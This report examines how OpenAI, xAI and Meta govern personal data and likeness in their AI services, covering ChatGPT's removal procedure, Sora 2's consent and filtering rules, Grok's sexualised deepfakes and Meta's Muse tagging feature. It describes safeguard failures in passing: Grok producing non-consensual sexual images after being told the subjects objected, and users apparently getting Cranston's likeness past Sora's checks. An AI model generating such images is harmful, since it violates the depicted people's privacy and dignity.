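OpenAI now has a formal procedure for people who want ChatGPT to stop giving out information about them. Its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* says anyone can apply, with or without an account, if they consider the information inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. They must identify the information, link to chats in which it appeared, explain their objection and prove their identity. A legally authorised representative can apply on their behalf.

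OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It is more likely to remove sensitive details about a private person's health, or information from someone's childhood, than information about a politician's work. It also considers how old the information is and what harm it might cause. If OpenAI refuses, the person can complain to their data-protection authority.

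The procedure puts much of the work on the person who complains. OpenAI judges accuracy from the evidence they send and says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts. Someone whose conviction was overturned can send the court decision, but someone falsely linked to an invented crime has no ruling to send. People also have to find the false answer before they can link to it, and ChatGPT may give that answer to other users but not to them.

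People filling in the form specify whether the problem is a name, an email address, a phone number or a particular web page. This suggests that OpenAI may now be able to suppress some items without blocking everything about a person, but the company does not explain how. It promises only to keep the information out of ChatGPT's responses, not to delete anything from the model or replace a wrong fact with a correct one. The information also stays on other websites and in search engines.

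Other companies that offer chatbots in Europe have the same duties under the GDPR to handle requests for correction and erasure.

OpenAI (2026) reports that it received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024 and completed about 98% of them at least in part. These figures do not show how well its procedure works, because most requests probably came from users who wanted to delete their own accounts or chats, which is much easier than stopping a chatbot from talking about someone.

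## Case reports: faces and characters in AI video and image services

A company that restricts faces and characters in video has to recognise them on screen, often when the user has not typed a name, whereas ChatGPT's filter on "David Mayer" only had to find two words in text. The company also has to decide whether to ask for permission first or wait for complaints. OpenAI tried both approaches with Sora 2, which generates short videos with sound and launched with an invitation-only app on 30 September 2025.

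### The rules at launch

OpenAI's rules let users make a video of a living person only if that person had agreed. Users could depict dead public figures without anyone's permission, and fictional characters unless their owners had objected.

People consented to appear in Sora videos by filming themselves in the app from several angles and recording themselves speaking, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*. This created a cameo, which other users could include in videos only with its owner's permission. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), owners could also see and delete any video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts, and could set standing preferences, such as always appearing in a fedora.

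People who had not enrolled depended on two rounds of checks, described in Sora 2's system card. Before Sora 2 generated a video, classifiers examined the prompt and any uploaded picture, and flagged requests were blocked. Afterward, other programs examined frames from the video, a transcript of the speech and a written description of the scene. These included a "reasoning monitor", a model that OpenAI had trained to apply its content policies to pictures as well as text. OpenAI also refused all video uploads and restricted photographs of realistic people, so users could not easily supply a stranger's face.

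Checking the transcript of a video's speech would not reveal an imitation of an actor's voice reading harmless lines, because a transcript records the words but not the voice. OpenAI said it blocked attempts to imitate living musicians, but conceded that perfect protection for audio was difficult.

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the checks on videos made from thousands of prompts that testers had designed to break its rules. For sexual content that used a person's likeness, the checks caught 98.4% of forbidden videos and wrongly blocked 2.4% of acceptable ones. OpenAI published no such figures for ordinary videos of people who had not consented or for fictional characters, both of which soon caused trouble.

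### From opt-out to opt-in for characters

Shortly before launching Sora 2, OpenAI told studios and talent agencies how to opt out. It would not accept a single request covering all of a studio's works, and rights holders had to report the specific violations they found, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*. OpenAI had itself criticised proposed opt-out systems as hard to implement.

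Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*, reported that Disney had opted out of Sora 2 and that users could not generate Spider-Man or Darth Vader. Neither Disney nor OpenAI explained how Disney had managed this without a blanket request. Many other characters remained available, and users made videos of Mario, of Pikachu on a barbecue and of SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi uniform.

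Within a week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in *Sora update #1* to give rights holders more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". They could specify how people may use a character, or forbid its use altogether. He said many rights holders were excited about "interactive fan fiction" but wanted to set its terms. OpenAI would try sharing revenue with those who took part. He also warned that some forbidden videos would still get through.

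Altman's wording left some doubt about what would happen to a character whose owner did nothing. Under a true opt-in rule, Sora would not generate that character. Jackson described the change as a move to opt-in, but also wrote that rights holders could still withdraw consent, which implies that some characters would stay available by default.

The app soon refused far more than it had at launch. About eight days after launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that the app would not generate Steamboat Willie or Winnie the Pooh, although both are in the public domain. A request for Dracula hanging out in Paris produced a warning about "similarity to third-party content".

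That wording suggests a check for resemblance, though a list of names could have triggered the same message. Either check would have difficulty with characters like Mickey Mouse, who have both public-domain and copyrighted versions. An opt-in rule makes the problem worse, because nobody owns the Dracula of Bram Stoker's 1897 novel, so nobody can give OpenAI permission to use him. To let such characters through, a company would need to research and compile a separate list of exceptions.

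### Who speaks for the dead

Sora allowed videos of dead public figures until someone objected. Users made videos of Michael Jackson performing stand-up comedy and Stephen Hawking doing tricks in his wheelchair. On 7 October, Robin Williams' daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. George Carlin's daughter said she received daily emails about videos of him and found fighting them overwhelming, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025).

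OpenAI replied that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. For "recently deceased" public figures, it would accept requests from authorised representatives or owners of the estate. It did not say how recent a death had to be.

Martin Luther King Jr. died in 1968, so he would not have qualified as "recently" deceased in the ordinary sense. Users had made realistic videos in which he stole from a grocery shop, fled from the police or said racist things. On 16 October, OpenAI and the King estate announced that the company had paused all depictions of him at the estate's request. No Film School's *Sora 2 Bans Celebrity Deepfakes After SAG, Bryan Cranston Complaints* quotes the statement, which repeated the free-speech argument but concluded that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. The statement no longer limited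 requests to the recently deceased.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that OpenAI had not explained whom it considered a historical figure under the new rule, or whether each family would have to apply separately. The rule also offers little to someone who left no estate or whose heirs cannot be found. OpenAI did not say how it would settle a disagreement between heirs, such as one child wanting to license a parent's likeness and another wanting to block it.

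OpenAI called the block a pause while it strengthened its guardrails, and Engadget inferred in *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* that the company might allow depictions of King again. During the block, a teacher could not use Sora to recreate the 1963 March on Washington with King in it. King's daughter Bernice answered the free-speech argument by writing that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech" and were "foolishness". That fairly describes the grocery-shop videos, but the block applied equally to respectful ones.

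Consequence's *OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* suggested that a powerful politician could be the next to pressure an AI company to block unflattering depictions. Sora already tried to block all depictions of living public figures who had not enrolled, whether or not they were flattering. A satirist therefore could not use it to mock a serving president who had not enrolled, even where the law would have protected the video.

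### Bryan Cranston had never opted in

Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, had not given OpenAI permission to use his likeness, so Sora should have refused to depict him. Users still generated videos of him in Sora's first weeks, and he took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union.

Two large talent agencies, Creative Artists Agency (CAA) and United Talent Agency, had already opted their clients out. Under OpenAI's stated rule, living actors should not have needed to opt out, which suggests that the agencies did not trust the rule or were unsure how it worked.

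On 20 October, Cranston, SAG-AFTRA, both agencies and the Association of Talent Agents issued a joint statement with OpenAI. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns*, OpenAI had strengthened its guardrails against copying voices and likenesses without consent and promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reported that, according to the union, OpenAI had also apologised. Cranston thanked the company for its policy and improved guardrails.

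OpenAI did not publish the prompts that produced Cranston's likeness or explain which check had failed. Users may have described him or named his role instead of him, or a classifier may have missed a request that named him. The agreement shows that OpenAI accepted responsibility for enforcing its opt-in rule, but the company did not publish a test of the improved checks, and there is no public evidence of how much enforcement improved.

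The consent register worked as intended for people who wanted to appear. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul opened his cameo to the public, and users made videos of him causing a scene on an aeroplane and being confronted by police over an invented hit-and-run. Rosenberg's *Forgiveness Before Permission* reports that his cameo received more than a billion views in six days. Paul was an investor in OpenAI, so his enthusiasm is weak evidence of how other celebrities would feel. On 29 October, OpenAI extended cameos to pets and invented personas, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas*. By then, the company Cameo, which sells personal videos from celebrities, had sued OpenAI over the feature's name.

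### Disney's licence and the end of Sora

Disney opted out of Sora at launch, but in December 2025 it signed a three-year agreement to license characters for use in Sora. Disney announced that users would be able to make videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars, and to use the characters in ChatGPT's image generator. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to show a selection of users' videos on its streaming service.

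The licence would have required more precise filters than a complete ban. It covered animated, masked and creature characters but excluded the likenesses and voices of actors. Sora could therefore show an illustrated Han Solo, but not one with the face of the actor who played him. The agreement also ruled out scenes with sex, drugs or alcohol, and meetings with other companies' characters, according to *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*. To enforce these terms, a filter would have to recognise Han Solo, how the video depicted him, what he was doing and who else was there.

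The companies never completed the deal. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the partnership was ending too. Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* states that no money had changed hands and that the news reportedly surprised Disney. Disney said publicly that it respected OpenAI's decision and would continue to work with AI platforms (AP, 2026).

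The day before the announcement, OpenAI had published new safety rules for Sora. Users could now turn uploaded photographs of friends and relatives into videos if they stated that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter content rules to these videos than to cameos and always added a watermark when users shared them. Still, the change weakened the original principle that the person depicted had to enrol, because OpenAI now accepted the uploader's word and had no obvious way to verify it.

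The new rules had little time to take effect. OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April and scheduled the API to close on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* later reported that the company intended to bring Sora back.

It is hard to tell whether the restrictions contributed to Sora's failure. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) argues that they reduced interest in the app, which had reached a million downloads in about a week and a half. But novelty apps often fade without new restrictions, and the service was expensive to run. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) emphasised how much computing power Sora used when all the leading AI companies were short of it. OpenAI said Sora's research team would continue its work on simulating the physical world to advance robotics.

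### Grok Imagine: any real person, but not undressed

Elon Musk's company xAI was more permissive with its chatbot Grok, restricting certain kinds of picture rather than requiring consent from the people depicted. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis, without clothes or in sexual poses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported two separate estimates that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

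On 14 January, xAI said it had introduced technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). This rule applied to all users everywhere. But xAI promised to block newly generated pictures of real people in such clothing only in places where they were illegal, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains.

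Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok's restrictions on sexualised images. Grok's public account produced fewer of these images than before, but the chatbot still made them on request, even after the reporters told it that the people shown did not consent (LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*).

Five months after the January promise, celebrity deepfakes were still appearing. Antipov (2026), in *xAI обещала остановить дипфейки со знаменитостями в Grok Imagine*, summarises a WIRED investigation into Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. Journalists looked through hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of pages with explicit material, including deepfakes of famous women and at least one political figure. Some looked artificial and others photorealistic. Users had recently posted some of them on X.

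One of the new deepfakes showed a woman who had begun legal action against xAI in January over earlier ones. The company therefore knew she objected, and either had not blocked her likeness or had a block that failed. After the journalists contacted xAI and X, some of the pages stopped opening and X deleted posts. Removing those files did not by itself prevent anyone from generating more.

The journalists could not determine how often Grok Imagine produced such material, because they could see only what users had made public. Researchers told them that undressing real people had become harder since January, and users on specialist forums complained of stricter moderation. The restrictions had probably reduced the problem without solving it. Canada's privacy commissioner preliminarily concluded that xAI had not built in adequate protection from the start. The commissioner had not yet seen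 evidence that the later measures worked.

xAI said in its defence that it prohibited explicit deepfakes made without consent and had added restrictions. But it chose to allow other sexual content, which makes filtering harder because Grok has to detect nudity and also determine whether the person in the picture is real. It has little information for determining this when the person isn't famous.

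### Meta's Muse: every public account

Meta launched its image generator Muse Image on 7 July 2026. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that Meta did not notify the tagged person, and that anyone who objected had to opt out.

The feature exposed private people because their Instagram photographs supplied the likeness. Image models can rarely draw such people from a name alone, so removing their names from the model's weights would not have helped.

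CAA objected the next day, saying that nobody should use a person's name, likeness or voice without "clear, documented consent" (Ray (2026), in *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). The agency wanted Meta to block everyone by default and let individuals opt in. SAG-AFTRA advised all Instagram users, not only its members, to opt out. The advocacy group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy.

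Meta at first defended its rules. According to Tubefilter (2026), a spokesperson said that Meta automatically excluded private accounts and those of users under 18, and that adults with public accounts could opt out in a few clicks. Meta also said the generator had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory pictures of real people. These protections addressed the fear of abuse, but not CAA's objection that people should decide whether to appear at all.

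Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, three days after launching it (Lindsay, 2026, *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash*). The company said it had meant to offer a useful creative tool and give people control over their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark" (Euronext). Muse Image itself remained, and it had accepted photographs as input at launch, so someone who saved a picture from Instagram might still be able to upload it, depending on how well Meta's other checks worked.

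### What each default costs

| Service and subject | Default | Who had to act | How the company responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora: living people | Block without consent | OpenAI, by recognising them | Announced stronger checks 20 days after launch |
| Sora: the dead | Allow | The estate | Paused King 16 days after launch |
| Sora: characters at launch | Allow | The rights holder | Announced a new policy within a week |
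| Grok: real people | Allow, with limits on sexualised images | xAI, by recognising a real person and a forbidden kind of image | Announced limits within about three weeks of the flood; new deepfakes in June |
| Muse Image: adults with public accounts | Allow | The account holder | Withdrew the feature after three days |

OpenAI, xAI and Meta each tightened their rules after public criticism. Waiting may have made commercial sense. A legal commentator quoted by The Public's Radio said that American publicity and defamation laws vary by state and may not cover deepfakes, so a company could face "little legal downside" if it acted only after someone complained. Allowing everything at first also lets a company show users what the product can do and, as Altman hoped, persuade rights holders to take part.

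The burden falls on the people depicted. Rosenberg argues that OpenAI's approach left individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse and ask for it to be removed. They would have to repeat this for every service, each with its own form and rules. CAA can handle this work for its clients, but a teacher with a public Instagram account has no agent to watch for new features.

An opt-in rule spares her that work, but it succeeds only as far as the company can recognise people who never enrolled. For Cranston, OpenAI could at least have compared the output with thousands of public photographs. For an unknown person, it would need reference pictures that it does not have, or would have to block every realistic face that did not match a consenting user, including the invented people a film-maker may legitimately want. Meta avoided this problem by removing the tagging feature. The removal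 required no face recognition, but friends who were happy to appear in each other's pictures lost the feature too.

The companies probably responded faster in these cases than they would for most people, since King's estate, Cranston and CAA all had lawyers, public sympathy and press attention. OpenAI promised to answer complaints "expeditiously" but set no deadline, and none of the three companies published how long an ordinary complaint took. Even a quick block stops only new material, so copies that users have already downloaded can still circulate.

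Nobody measured how much lawful material the restrictions blocked. OpenAI's pre-launch tests found that Sora's checks wrongly stopped between 0.9% and 5.4% of acceptable videos, depending on the category, but the categories were subjects such as violence and self-harm. The refusals of Dracula and Steamboat Willie are anecdotes from the first weeks of one service. To find the rate, OpenAI would have had to test requests for public-domain characters, original heroes and lawful parodies, and publish how many Sora refused.
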